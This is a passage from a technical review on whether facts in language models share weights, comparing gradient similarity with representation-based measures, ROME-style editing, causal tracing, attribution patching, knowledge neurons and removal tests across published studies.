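| Llama-3 8B | Answer's log-probability | 0.31–0.47 | 0.70–0.80 |
| Llama-3 8B | All token scores | 0.39–0.47 | 0.80–0.88 |

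CLaRE did better in all 30 comparisons. It also needs far less storage. For Llama-3, one fact takes about 16 kilobytes with CLaRE and 32 gigabytes with GradSim.

The ripple effects stayed small until the CLaRE score, a cosine similarity, reached about 0.7, and then rose sharply. Even above 0.7, some control facts hardly changed. In GPT2-XL, the capitals of Denmark and Sweden had a score of 0.88, but editing the model to make London the capital of Denmark changed the log-probability of "Stockholm" by only 0.07.

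Baser and colleagues list this pair among several with high scores and minimal ripple effects, but some of the others had sizable ones. After an edit changed Italy's official language to French in the model, the log-probability of "Dutch" as the language of the Dutch Republic changed by 2.12. If they used natural logarithms, that is about an eightfold change in probability.

### How an edit reaches other facts

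ROME's editing formula explains much of CLaRE's success. ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP block, W, as a memory that returns a value Wk for each key k (the input activation). To change a fact, ROME modifies W so that it returns a new value vₑ for the fact's key kₑ. Many changes to W would achieve this, so ROME uses the one that disturbs the values of other keys the least.

Write Δ for the change to W, r = vₑ − Wkₑ for the difference between the new and old values, and K for a matrix whose columns are a large sample of keys. ROME minimizes the total squared disturbance |ΔK|² while requiring Δkₑ = r. The solution is

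Δ = r (C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ), where C = KKᵀ

Meng and colleagues estimate C, the uncentered covariance of the keys, from Wikipedia text. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out what the edit does to another fact with key kⱼ. Its value changes by

Δkⱼ = p r, where p = (kₑᵀC⁻¹kⱼ) / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ)

Every other fact therefore receives the same vector r, multiplied by p, which measures how well its key matches the edited fact's key and equals 1 for the edited fact itself. The formula doesn't include the other fact's answer or error signal. A measure that compares input activations is thus close to the editing rule, so we should expect it to predict the rule's side effects. All five methods in the CLaRE experiment belong to ROME's family of locate-then-edit methods, so the results may not carry over to ordinary fine-tuning.

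The effect of r on a particular answer still depends on the later layers and the competing answers. This may be why CLaRE predicted the change in all token scores better than the change in the answer's log-probability, for every combination of model and editing method. It may also help explain why *PrivUn*, a study of unlearning, found the opposite ranking, with gradients ahead of internal vectors. Unlearning methods usually update the model along gradients, and the study measured forgetting, which is a change in one direction, so the error signals should matter more.

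The formula also differs from CLaRE in an important way, because it weights the match by the inverse covariance. Suppose that keys have two uncorrelated entries, with an average square of 100 for the first and 1 for the second. The edited fact has the key (10, 1), and two other facts have the keys (10, −1) and (10, 3). Both have a plain cosine of 0.98 with the edited key. But for the first,

p = (100/100 − 1/1) / (100/100 + 1/1) = 0

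and for the second, p = (1 + 3)/2 = 2. The edit leaves the first fact's value unchanged and changes the second fact's value by twice as much as the edited fact's.

Hu and colleagues calculated p for many pairs of facts in several model families, including GPT-2, Llama and Pythia. Most values were very close to zero, but a few were large. This may explain why ripple effects jump above a cosine of 0.7. A moderate plain cosine may come entirely from components that most keys share, and the inverse covariance gives those components little weight. Baser and colleagues suggest instead that 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees, marks a boundary in the space of representations. Calculating p for their pairs would help decide between these explanations.

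A match between two keys doesn't necessarily mean that the facts are related. Hu and colleagues attribute the nonzero matches to superposition, which occurs when a network represents more things than it has dimensions. In three dimensions, for example, no more than three directions can all be at right angles to each other. An edit may therefore disturb an unrelated fact because the model had no direction left at right angles to the others. Small matches can also add up over many edits. If 100 edits each have a match of 0.01 with a fact and push its value in the same direction by equal amounts, together they disturb it as much as one direct edit would. In practice, pushes in different directions would partly cancel.

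### Facts about the same subject

Representation similarity works worst for different facts about the same subject. ROME calculates the key by averaging over 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name, so the key depends on the subject, not the relation. When ROME edits the fact that Paris is the capital of France, a question about the river in Paris has nearly the same key at "Paris". The question's p is therefore close to 1, and it receives almost all of r.

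The choice of the new value, vₑ, preserves the fact about the river. Meng and colleagues choose vₑ to produce the new answer while keeping the model's predictions after "Paris is a" about the same. Representation similarity contains no information about vₑ, so we can't use it to predict which facts about Paris will change. That is the main question in RippleEdits, where many test questions concern the edited subject.

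CLaRE is better suited to finding other subjects at risk. In one large group of closely connected facts in GPT-J, 87.9 percent of the links were between different subjects. Baser and colleagues also rank facts by how many others they "affect". Kate Winslet's citizenship ranks first in GPT-J, with 1,257 facts. This number counts the facts with a cosine above 0.7, and not all of them would necessarily change if someone edited Winslet's citizenship.

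### Was the comparison fair to GradSim?

Both ripple measures ignore direction, whereas GradSim can be negative. Baser and colleagues don't mention taking its absolute value, and using the signed value would put GradSim at a disadvantage. Suppose four pairs have gradient cosines of −0.6, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and the edit changes the answers by those amounts. GradSim predicts every change perfectly, but its rank correlation with the absolute sizes of the changes is −0.2, because the pair that changes most has the lowest cosine.

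CLaRE has the same problem in principle, since p can be negative too. In GPT2-XL, one cluster of pairs had CLaRE scores around −0.35. How much the problem affected GradSim depends on how many of its values were negative, which the paper doesn't report. Repeating the analysis with absolute values for both measures would show how much it affected each.

The two measures also use different parts of the model. GradSim compares gradients over all the weights, while CLaRE compares representations at the subject token, where the edit acts, in a layer near the edit. When Baser and colleagues tried CLaRE at every layer, the chosen layer was always within one percentage point of the best. Restricting GradSim to the edited matrix might have improved it, as in the earlier two-layer example. Some of CLaRE's lead may therefore come from its choice of layer and token.

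Baser and colleagues also selected the pairs to cover a wide range of ripple sizes. This probably raised the correlations for both measures, because most random pairs would have small ripple effects that are hard to rank.

The Llama-3 results have an unexplained inconsistency. The layer-by-layer analysis is supposed to use the same pairs, editing methods and ripple measure as the main comparison. At the same layer, it gives CLaRE correlations of 0.62 to 0.71 with the change in all token scores, while the main comparison gives 0.80 to 0.88. The results for the other two models also differ, mostly by less. Even the lower Llama-3 figures are well above GradSim's 0.39 to 0.47, but using them cuts CLaRE's average lead on that measure from 93 to 48 percent.

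### Where gradients and representations disagree

Outside knowledge editing, two texts can also have similar representations without having similar gradients, or the reverse. *GRADIENTSPACE* (Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2025) took 500 sentence pairs from a standard test of similarity in meaning and compared the cosine similarity of their input embeddings with that of their gradients in Llama-2 7B. It reports a poor correlation but gives no coefficient. The gradients covered only LoRA weights, which are small trainable matrices added to a frozen model. The comparison used input embeddings, so it doesn't show how well activations from a middle layer would have matched the gradients.

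In the same paper, Sridharan and colleagues also sorted training examples into groups with similar gradients, then trained a single linear layer on top of a small, frozen text model to assign new examples to those groups. The layer was 99.4 percent accurate, so the text representations contained nearly all the information needed to predict an example's group, even though a plain cosine did not capture how similar the gradients of two sentences were. Unlike a cosine, which treats all directions equally, a trained layer can give more weight to the ones that matter. The task was also easier because the groups were broad, such as stories about children or questions about investments.

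*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* compared the two measures as ways to explain a classifier's prediction. For each test example, the researchers used each measure to find the most similar training example and checked whether it belonged to the same class. On average, the classes matched 99.6 percent of the time with gradient cosine and 88.8 percent with the cosine of the last hidden layer.

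But gradients have an advantage in this test because the error signal depends on the label. The researchers also ran a harder test, in which they randomly merged the original classes into two new ones and trained a classifier on those. A cat and a frog might now have the same label, but the measure still had to match cats with cats. Error signals alone did no better than chance.

| Measure | Same class | Same original class after merging |
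|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Cosine of the last hidden layer | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine of all hidden layers | 0.871 | 0.738 |

When the label could no longer identify the match, the gradient's lead over all hidden layers shrank to 0.015, which is small compared with the variation between experiments. A label is like the answer "France", which many facts share, and the original class is like a particular fact. The experiments used small classifiers for images, short texts and tables, but the results suggest that a gradient's apparent advantage may come largely from the answer.

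### Shared geometry without shared facts

Similar representations don't guarantee that a model can use a fact from one context in another. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained bilingual models from scratch on data that included 2,048 invented facts (for example, that Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles). They controlled how often each fact appeared in each language, then used the models' answers to estimate how much seeing a fact in one language helped with questions in the other. A score of 1 percent means that 100 exposures in the other language help as much as one in the language of the question.

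The score for English and Arabic was 0.9 percent in a model with 360 million weights and 5.9 percent in one with 7 billion. To rule out differences in grammar and culture, Gaber and colleagues then trained models on two copies of English that were identical except that each had its own set of tokens. The facts still did not transfer. The table compares three versions of this experiment in the smaller model.

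| How the two copies were trained | Transfer score | Similarity of overall geometry | Cosine of matching tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tokens | −2.6% | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| 60 percent of documents mixed the copies | 71.8% | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Matching tokens started with the same embedding | 78.6% | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The third column uses linear CKA, which measures how closely the internal patterns of two sets of vectors match, for example whether "cat" is close to "dog" in both, even if the two sets point in entirely different directions. In the first row, the model had learned much the same pattern twice, but a word and its copy were no more alike than two random words (the score of −2.6 percent is indistinguishable from zero).

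The two copies inside this model were about as similar in geometry as copies taken from separately trained models. Separate models have no weights in common, so this kind of similarity can't be evidence that two facts share weights. It may only mean that both sets of vectors came from the same kind of text.

Direct cosine similarity, the kind CLaRE uses, did rise along with transfer, but Gaber and colleagues compared the vectors of single tokens, while CLaRE compares activations from whole prompts. They also tried training a model to give matching English and Arabic passages similar activations, which raised the transfer score to at most 2.5 percent. That is within the noise, and the passages were only approximately matched, so this is only weak evidence that similar activations aren't enough for transfer.

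Tying part of each embedding gave clearer results. The transfer score was 8.6 percent when a word and its copy shared 20 percent of their embedding entries, and 82.7 percent when they shared 50 percent. But the shared embeddings had to represent the same words in both copies of English. When the researchers used a single set of tokens for both copies but shuffled which word each token stood for in the second, the transfer score was again −2.6 percent, even though the copies shared every embedding and every layer.

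## Does causal tracing find the same shared storage?

Causal tracing changes activations inside a model and measures what happens to the answer. This tests whether the model needs those activations to answer, which comparing the vectors from two prompts doesn't show. ROME and CLaRE both use causal tracing to choose a layer. If causal tracing showed where a model stores each fact, researchers could check whether facts with similar gradients trace to the same place.

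### Three runs of the model

Meng and colleagues run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle", and they save every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle". The model loses track of the subject and usually gives a wrong answer.
3. In the restoration run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer. The later layers then compute as usual.

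Write P\*(o) for the probability of the correct answer o in the corrupted run, and P\*ₕ(o) for its probability after restoring the activation h. The indirect effect of h is

IE(h) = P\*ₕ(o) − P\*(o)

Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 0.92 in the clean run, 0.02 in the corrupted run and 0.32 in the corrupted run with h restored. The indirect effect is 0.30, so restoring h recovers a third of the lost probability.

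In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 factual statements. Restoring the activation at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

Meng and colleagues then repeated the restorations while holding the restored token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring activations in the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring those in higher layers still did. The early activations therefore seem to have their effect through the middle MLP blocks.

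From this they proposed that the middle MLP blocks recall a subject's properties at its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle blocks could hold any fact equally well. To test the proposal, they used ROME to insert new facts into GPT-2 XL at different layers and tokens. Edits made at the subject's last token carried over best to new wordings, with a peak at layer 18, close to where tracing had found the largest effects.

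### How precise is a trace?

*Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) also found the strongest effects at the subject's last token in newer models, namely GPT-J, two Qwen models and LLaMA-3-8B. The layer where effects are strongest is less consistent. In GPT-J, formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule traced to layers 2 to 4, while concrete instances of it traced to layers 13 to 15. *Moir* (2026) found that the peak in one Qwen3 model moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after the model was trained to follow instructions.

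Even rewording a prompt can move the peak. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" to layer 16, but "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" to layer 12. For the Space Needle's location, a prompt beginning "You can find the" traced to layer 14 and another wording traced to layer 18. In these few examples, the peaks are two layers apart for similar wordings of different facts and four layers apart for different wordings of the same fact. Peak layers are therefore weak evidence of whether two facts are stored together.

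### Same layer, perpendicular gradients

Causal tracing identifies which activations carry an answer through one forward pass, while gradient similarity measures whether training on two facts would push the weights in the same direction. Their results can therefore differ even when both methods work perfectly.

Causal tracing can locate two facts in the same layer even when they use different weights. Suppose both facts depend on the output of one MLP matrix with two columns. Fact A's input activation is (1, 0), so it uses only the first column, and fact B's is (0, 1), so it uses only the second. For each fact, corrupting the subject changes the matrix's output, and restoring that output brings the answer back, so both facts trace to this layer. But the gradient dot product at the matrix is the error similarity times the input similarity, which is 0, so the gradient cosine is also 0 whatever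 the answers are.

With inputs of (1, 1) and (1, −1), both facts use both columns, but they still trace to the same layer and their gradient cosine is still 0. Causal tracing and gradient similarity therefore can't distinguish this case from the previous one. Removing a column does distinguish them, because it damages only one fact in the previous case and both facts in this one.

Conversely, gradient similarity can include parts of the computation that causal tracing leaves out. In a GPT-style model, noise added to "France" in "The capital of France is" can't affect the earlier tokens "The capital of". Their activations are the same in the clean and corrupted runs, so restoring them has no effect. But "The capital of Italy is" produces exactly the same activations at those tokens, and they can contribute to the similarity of the two facts' gradients.

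### Does a trace show where to edit?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether a fact is easiest to change in the layer where tracing locates it. They took 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly and used ROME to edit each one at nine of the model's 28 layers, one layer at a time. They scored each edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase. If the probability rose from 0.1 to 0.91, for example, the score would be 0.81/0.9 = 0.9.

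At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 percent, and the two together explained 94.8 percent.

These figures partly reflect how well ROME worked. Its average score was above 96 percent in every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Much of the 94.7 percent probably comes from the one layer where ROME did worse. ROME's success in so many layers is still a problem for the localization claim, because it could change facts far from where tracing had located them.

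Hase and colleagues also tried four other goals, including erasing the correct answer and making it more likely, using ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning. Across all these conditions, layer choice explained an average of 58.5 percent of the variation, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The link was strongest when they fine-tuned the model to give the correct answer despite a corrupted subject, which is nearly the same task as tracing.

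They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers have added to the residual stream. If so, many layers could store a given fact, even though only some actually do. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that the middle layers are interchangeable, which implies part of this, but the edits also worked well outside the middle layers.

### Replies and later tests

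*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites follow-up work that confirmed the weak link between tracing effects and editing success in more models. Its own method chooses layers using the gradients of both the old and the new answer, whereas GradSim uses only those of the old answer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports mixed results for two models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation between tracing effects and editing success across layers was 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in the other.

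The correlation of 0.98 compares layers, whereas Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing a particular fact helps choose the layer to edit for that fact. The two results don't contradict each other, because tracing could identify a good region for editing facts in general without helping much with any particular fact.

Another reply is that an edit that scores well on one prompt may still be in the wrong place. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the components that look up a fact from those that later extract the answer. It proposes editing the lookup stage, because otherwise the fact may remain in the residual stream and someone could find another way to extract it.

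In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) question whether a successful edit is evidence of where a model encodes something. They studied truthfulness instead of individual facts, in a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method had identified 16 heads that seemed to encode truthfulness, and simple edits worked better at those heads than at random ones. But when Wang and Veitch optimized the edits, editing random heads often worked just as well. Of the 24 heads they tested one at a time, there were five where editing that head alone was as effective as fine-tuning across the whole model.

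This weakens the argument that ROME's success shows facts are stored in the middle MLP blocks. Similarly, if an edit at some layer changes the model's answers about two facts, we learn only that the layer can influence both answers. The model may not have stored either fact there.

### Attribution patching

Restoring every activation separately takes many runs. For a ten-token prompt in a model with 48 layers, it takes 480. Attribution patching estimates all these effects from one backward pass. Let M be a score such as the answer's log-probability, a an activation in the corrupted run, and a′ the same activation in the clean run. Then

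M(a′) − M(a) ≈ ∇ₐM · (a′ − a)

As *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) explains, this is a first-order approximation, like the one for a small training step. But ∇ₐM is the gradient with respect to an activation, whereas GradSim compares gradients with respect to weights. If a is the output of a weight matrix and M is the log-probability, ∇ₐM is the error signal from the earlier derivation with its sign reversed. Backpropagation combines the error signal with the matrix's input to get the weight gradient, while attribution patching combines it with the change in the matrix's output.

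Two facts can have equal attribution scores and perpendicular weight gradients. Suppose ∇ₐM is (3, 0) for one fact and (0, 3) for another, and the activation differences are (2, 0) and (0, 2). Both scores are 6, but the error signals are perpendicular, so the gradient cosine at this matrix is 0 if only this token contributes.

The estimates can also be inaccurate. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared them with real interventions and found an R² of 0.27. On average, the estimates were about twice the true effects. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that a few components can cause most of the error. In GPT-2, four components caused 80 percent of it. Measuring those few effects exactly would therefore remove much of the error.

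*AtP* (2024) reports that attribution patching can miss important components, for example when attention is saturated and a small change has almost no effect. The method still did better than the other fast approximations in that study.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for individual MLP neurons that express a fact. For each neuron, they raised its activation from zero to its normal value w in 20 steps and added up the gradient of the answer's probability P along the way:

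Attr = w ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

Here P′ is the rate at which the probability changes with the neuron's activation. If the other neurons in the layer stay fixed, the integral equals P(w) − P(0), the probability lost by switching off that neuron alone. Integrating over the whole path avoids the error of a single linear estimate. Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored highly for most wordings of a fact, which left about four per fact out of the 36,864 such neurons in BERT, an early language model.

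The number of neurons that two facts have in common is then a possible measure of shared storage. For comparison, Dai and colleagues also selected neurons by how active they were.

| | Chosen by attribution | Chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |

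The overlap depends heavily on how the neurons are selected. Facts with different relations share few neurons in one column and nearly half in the other. Even 0.09 is about 200 times the overlap expected from random sets of this size, partly because most of the neurons are in the top layers. Facts with the same relation also share prompt templates, so some of their shared neurons may respond to the wording.

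Switching off a fact's knowledge neurons lowered the probability of its answer by an average of 29 percent, compared with 1.5 percent for neurons chosen by activation. Dai and colleagues also removed the 20 neurons that appeared most often among facts about birthplaces. Perplexity, which rises as a model gives the correct words less probability, increased by 107 percent for birthplaces and by 1 percent for other relations. When they did the same for work locations, the increases were 141 and 10 percent. These results suggest that facts with the same relation share some weights, but they don't show which pairs of facts share them.

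*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that the same method works for grammar. It identified one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Switching off the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but it also made "scattered" less likely, which often comes before plural nouns but isn't plural itself. The neuron seems to reflect both the grammatical rule and which words tend to occur together. Two facts could share such a neuron because their answers are similar kinds of word.

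Switching off the grammar neurons changed at most 5.2 percent of the model's choices. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite success rates of 1.7 to 47.9 percent for edits based on knowledge neurons. They conclude that MLP neurons store "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge. The evidence supports the narrower claim that a few high-scoring neurons are usually not enough to determine an answer. A neuron can contribute to a fact without being specific to it, and two facts that depend on the same neuron would still share weights.

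Niu and colleagues also found that many causal traces don't show the clear division between middle MLP blocks and later attention. They agree with Hase and colleagues about tracing, but reject the suggestion that understanding a model's mechanisms may not help researchers change it. They think researchers need to study the whole circuit behind an answer, including attention.

### Removing what one fact needs

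A direct test of whether facts A and B share weights is to find the weights that A needs, remove them and measure the change in B's loss. The search for A's weights must not use B. The increase in B's loss should then be compared with the increase for control facts that the model predicted equally well before the removal, including some with the same answer or template as A. If B's log-probability falls by 2.0 and the controls' by 0.4, the extra loss is 1.6. Removing the same number of random weights from the same layers would show how much of this is general damage. The test should also be run from B to A, because the dependence may be one-way.

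*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) applied much of this design to arithmetic written as symbols, code and word problems. The researchers identified the important neurons for each format separately, then selected those common to all three. Performance fell quickly when they removed the shared neurons, but changed little when they removed the same number of random ones. Keeping only the shared neurons in the late MLP layers preserved nearly all of the performance.

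Liu and colleagues ran a similar test for facts, at the level of relations. They switched off the 3,000 neurons chosen for a relation, then tested 50 facts with the same relation whose subjects had not been used to choose those neurons. Accuracy fell for most relations, while switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference. Facts with the same relation therefore seem to share weights even when their subjects differ.

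Liu and colleagues identified the neurons using English prompts, but switching them off in the 7-billion-parameter model also lowered accuracy in nearly all of the five other languages tested. Qin and colleagues found GradSim values near zero for most translated facts in another model. If both results held in one model, there would be shared weights that the gradient cosine does not detect. But Liu and colleagues studied neurons for a whole relation, so two translations of one fact could still each rely on separate weights as well.

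Elhelo and colleagues studied individual facts, but their search penalized any set of components whose removal affected other facts, which steered it away from shared weights. Dropping the penalty for one chosen fact, while keeping it for the controls, would let their method test whether that fact shares weights with the target fact. They already did something similar for pairs of question formats.

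Their results also show how a removal test can miss stored knowledge. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the components for a landmark's country in one format lowered accuracy by 20 to 72 percent when the model answered directly, but by only 12 to 30 percent when it could reason in writing first. A model may thus have another way to reach fact B, so B can survive the removal of weights it normally depends on.

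Finding A's weights is also difficult. *LACUNA* (2026) warns that checking a localization method against locations chosen by another such method measures only whether the two agree. For the same reason, choosing A's weights by their gradients would make it less surprising if the removal test agreed with GradSim. Removal itself provides some independent evidence. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) scored each parameter by how much it had helped lower the loss on memorized passages during training. Removing a tiny share of the parameters in a Pythia model nearly eliminated recitation and left the loss on control text unchanged. But passages that a model can recite word for word may be easier to isolate than facts it can express in many ways.

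Unlearning experiments give less direct evidence. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and unlearning methods fixed and varied only the model. Models with more separate representations lost less of the knowledge they were supposed to keep, which supports the idea that facts with shared structure tend to change together. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, more connected facts tended to survive less well after training in reverse (correlations of −0.25 to −0.14) but better after another unlearning method (0.16 to 0.33), so the relationship between connectedness and forgetting can depend on the method.

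Neither Liu and colleagues nor Elhelo and colleagues compared the effects of removal with the gradient cosines of the same facts. Pairs with competing answers, such as the capitals of France and Italy, would be especially useful for this comparison. If removing the parts of the model that one fact needs also damages the other fact, and their gradient cosine is negative, then the two facts share weights that training on one would push in the opposite direction from training on the other.

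## What happens in models whose structure is known?

In a pretrained model, nobody knows in advance which facts share weights. Researchers can compare gradient cosines with edits, internal vectors or removal tests, but when two methods disagree, researchers have no correct answer to check them against. They can get part of that answer by designing the training data or by using tasks whose structure linguists or mathematicians have already worked out.

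Such experiments usually control what a model has to learn but not how it does so. A model might use the same weights for two unrelated tasks, or learn the same rule twice, in different weights. So researchers have to check the model's internals before judging whether a similarity score is right.

### Two kinds of arithmetic

Adam and colleagues tested the loss kernel on a two-layer transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97. The loss kernel compares how two examples' losses vary when the weights change slightly. In arithmetic modulo 97, numbers wrap around after 96, so 90 + 10 is 3. Dividing a by b means finding the number that gives a when multiplied by b. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1.

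The researchers gave each operation its own set of tokens to encourage separate mechanisms. They trained the model until it got every training example right, then compared 10,000 inputs, half from each operation. As the theory predicts for tasks with separate weights, the covariances between addition and division clustered narrowly around zero, while those within each operation were much larger.

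A single axis of variation in the losses separated the operations with an AUC of 0.931. Given a random addition problem and a random division problem, the axis puts them in the right order 93.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. This AUC is based on how each example's own loss changes, not on the covariances between pairs.

The researchers designed the task to produce independent mechanisms, but they say they don't understand the model well enough to confirm that the two operations use separate weights. The separate tokens guarantee part of the result, because each operation has its own embeddings and its own rows in the output layer. It is less clear whether the operations share weights in the attention and MLP blocks, and removing parts of those blocks would be a better test. The experiment didn't include gradient cosines, so it doesn't show whether GradSim would have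 found the same separation.

Adam and colleagues also warn that random changes to the output weights can make the losses of all examples with the same label, or answer, rise and fall together. After ten sampling steps on an untrained model, they could recover the inputs' labels perfectly. An untrained model has stored no facts, so this similarity can't be a sign of shared knowledge. They say gradient-based methods have similar problems. GradSim users could check for this by calculating the cosines for the same pairs of facts in an untrained copy of the model.

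In another experiment, the researchers gave random labels to 1,000 of an image classifier's training images. No rule connects these images to their labels, so the classifier has to memorize each one. On a map of the loss correlations, the mislabeled images formed their own cluster, even though the researchers had picked them at random. Two examples may therefore have correlated losses because the model memorized both, even if they have no content in common.

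### Rules of grammar

English grammar provides another known structure to compare with gradient alignment. The 67 tests that Weber and colleagues used to compare overlap with alignment are grouped into broader grammatical phenomena, such as agreement between a determiner and its noun. In the largest model, the alignment between two tests had a correlation of 0.44 with whether they belonged to the same phenomenon, but only 0.18 with the vocabulary they shared. This suggests that alignment in these small models reflected more than shared words. During pretraining, overlap increased between tests generally, while alignment increased mainly between tests of the same phenomenon.

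But the linguists' grouping doesn't always match what the model learned. Training on one test of binding (the rules for what a word like "himself" can refer to) had almost no effect on the other binding tests. The model seems to have learned each test separately, so a low cosine between the gradients of two binding tests would accurately reflect the model, even though linguists treat the tests as one phenomenon.

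*Understanding or Memorizing?* (Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold, 2026) studies the German words for "the". German has six singular forms, which depend on the noun's gender and case, and some have several uses. "Der", for example, goes with masculine subjects and with feminine nouns in the dative and genitive. A model that followed the grammatical rule would treat these uses of "der" differently.

For each change of article in one grammatical setting, such as from "der" to "die" with feminine genitive nouns, the researchers subtracted the gradient for the wrong article from the gradient for the correct one. They trained a small network to turn these differences into a single update direction and to produce no update for the other settings. They then listed the 1,000 weights each direction changed most, in six models with 109 million to 3.2 billion parameters.

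When two settings involved the same pair of articles, their lists overlapped heavily. The highest overlap in each group of such settings, averaged over the six models, was 75 to 90 percent, compared with 39 percent in a control group of settings that had no articles in common. The control group had six pairs of settings from which to take the highest overlap, while one article group had a single pair and still reached 76 percent, so the number of pairs can't explain the difference. Even 39 percent is far above chance, which is about 0.001 percent for two random lists of 1,000 weights in a model with 109 million. Some weights therefore seem to matter for almost any change of article.

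The updates also affected settings they were not meant to change. In GermanBERT, the update for changing "der" to "die" with feminine genitive nouns raised the probability of "die" by 1.85 percentage points in that setting. The same update raised it by 1.40 points with feminine dative nouns and by 0.66 points with masculine subjects, where "die" is always wrong.

Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorized associations. Shared answer words may also explain some of the overlap, because the settings in each group had the same two possible answers and those in the control group did not. The study compared learned update directions, not raw gradient cosines, but a shared answer can affect both. The results are good evidence of coupled change and of overlap among the weights that updates change most, but this overlap does not mean that the model applies a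 common grammatical rule.

### Clusters of skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, used gradient cosines to search a language model for its basic units of skill, which they call quanta. A quantum might retrieve a fact or continue a number sequence. They reasoned that if a model uses the same internal module for two predictions, the gradients for that module's weights may be similar, so they used gradient similarity as a proxy for "mechanistic similarity", much as Qin and colleagues later did for facts.

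Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that a Pythia model with 19 million weights predicted correctly and confidently, and sorted them into 400 clusters by gradient similarity, leaving out the embedding and output layers. They inspected the clusters by hand and found that most contained predictions of the same token, usually for what looked like a coherent reason. In one more abstract cluster, every example continued a numbered sequence, but the next number was different each time. A shared answer can't explain that cluster, which makes it better evidence than the others. However, they note that the clusters only provide examples of skills and don't explain the mechanisms behind them.

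The method was also tested on an artificial problem with 500 known subtasks. Each input was a string of zeros and ones, and one part of the string marked the subtask. Each subtask had its own three positions in the rest of the string, and the network had to compute whether those positions contained an odd number of ones.

Inputs from the same subtask had more similar gradients on average, but the clusters did not match the subtasks exactly. By design, the k-th most common subtask occurred with a frequency proportional to k^−1.4, while the cluster sizes followed an exponent of about −1.1. The tenth most common subtask is 4 percent as frequent as the most common one under the true exponent, but would be 8 percent as frequent under the recovered one.

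Even the higher similarity within subtasks may simply come from how the inputs mark each subtask. A weight attached to an input of zero has a gradient of zero, so the weights attached to a subtask's marker have a nonzero gradient only for inputs from that subtask. This alone makes gradients within a subtask more alike, even before training. Leaving those weights out of the comparison, or repeating it in an untrained network, would show how much of the similarity comes from learned mechanisms.

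Michaud and colleagues call it "likely unrealistic" to assume that each prediction depends on a single quantum, and suggest that quanta may depend on each other in a hierarchy. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) notes that their later work considered hierarchies and compositions of skills. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) also deals with hierarchy and the "nonlocality" of skills. If skills build on each other or are spread across a network, putting each prediction in only one cluster can't show which weights the skills share.

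### Facts in reverse

The two questions in the reversal curse are about exactly the same fact. Berglund and colleagues invented their facts, so they knew the models had never seen them in the other order. When asked in reverse, the models gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. But models can work out the reverse when the original statement appears in the prompt, so they don't lack the necessary logic.

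Grosse and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. A training text could strongly influence an answer if its key phrases came in the same order as in the prompt and answer. Flipping the order reduced the influence to almost zero. Since an influence function is a gradient dot product with a correction for curvature, this suggests a fact and its reversal have nearly unrelated gradients.

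This could mean that a model stores the two directions separately, or that it stores the fact once and can retrieve it in only one direction. The second happens in a model with a single weight matrix that has one column for each subject and one row for each possible answer. Training it to answer "France" when asked about Paris raises the weight in the Paris column and the France row. A question about France uses the France column, which hasn't changed, so the model can't answer it. But the matrix still contains the information, and anyone who read along the France row would find Paris.

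If the model then learns the reverse, training raises a different weight, in the France column and the Paris row. The model now has two copies of the fact, and removing one leaves the other intact. The gradients for the two directions are at right angles both before and after the second copy exists, so we can't tell from a cosine of zero whether the model has one copy or two.

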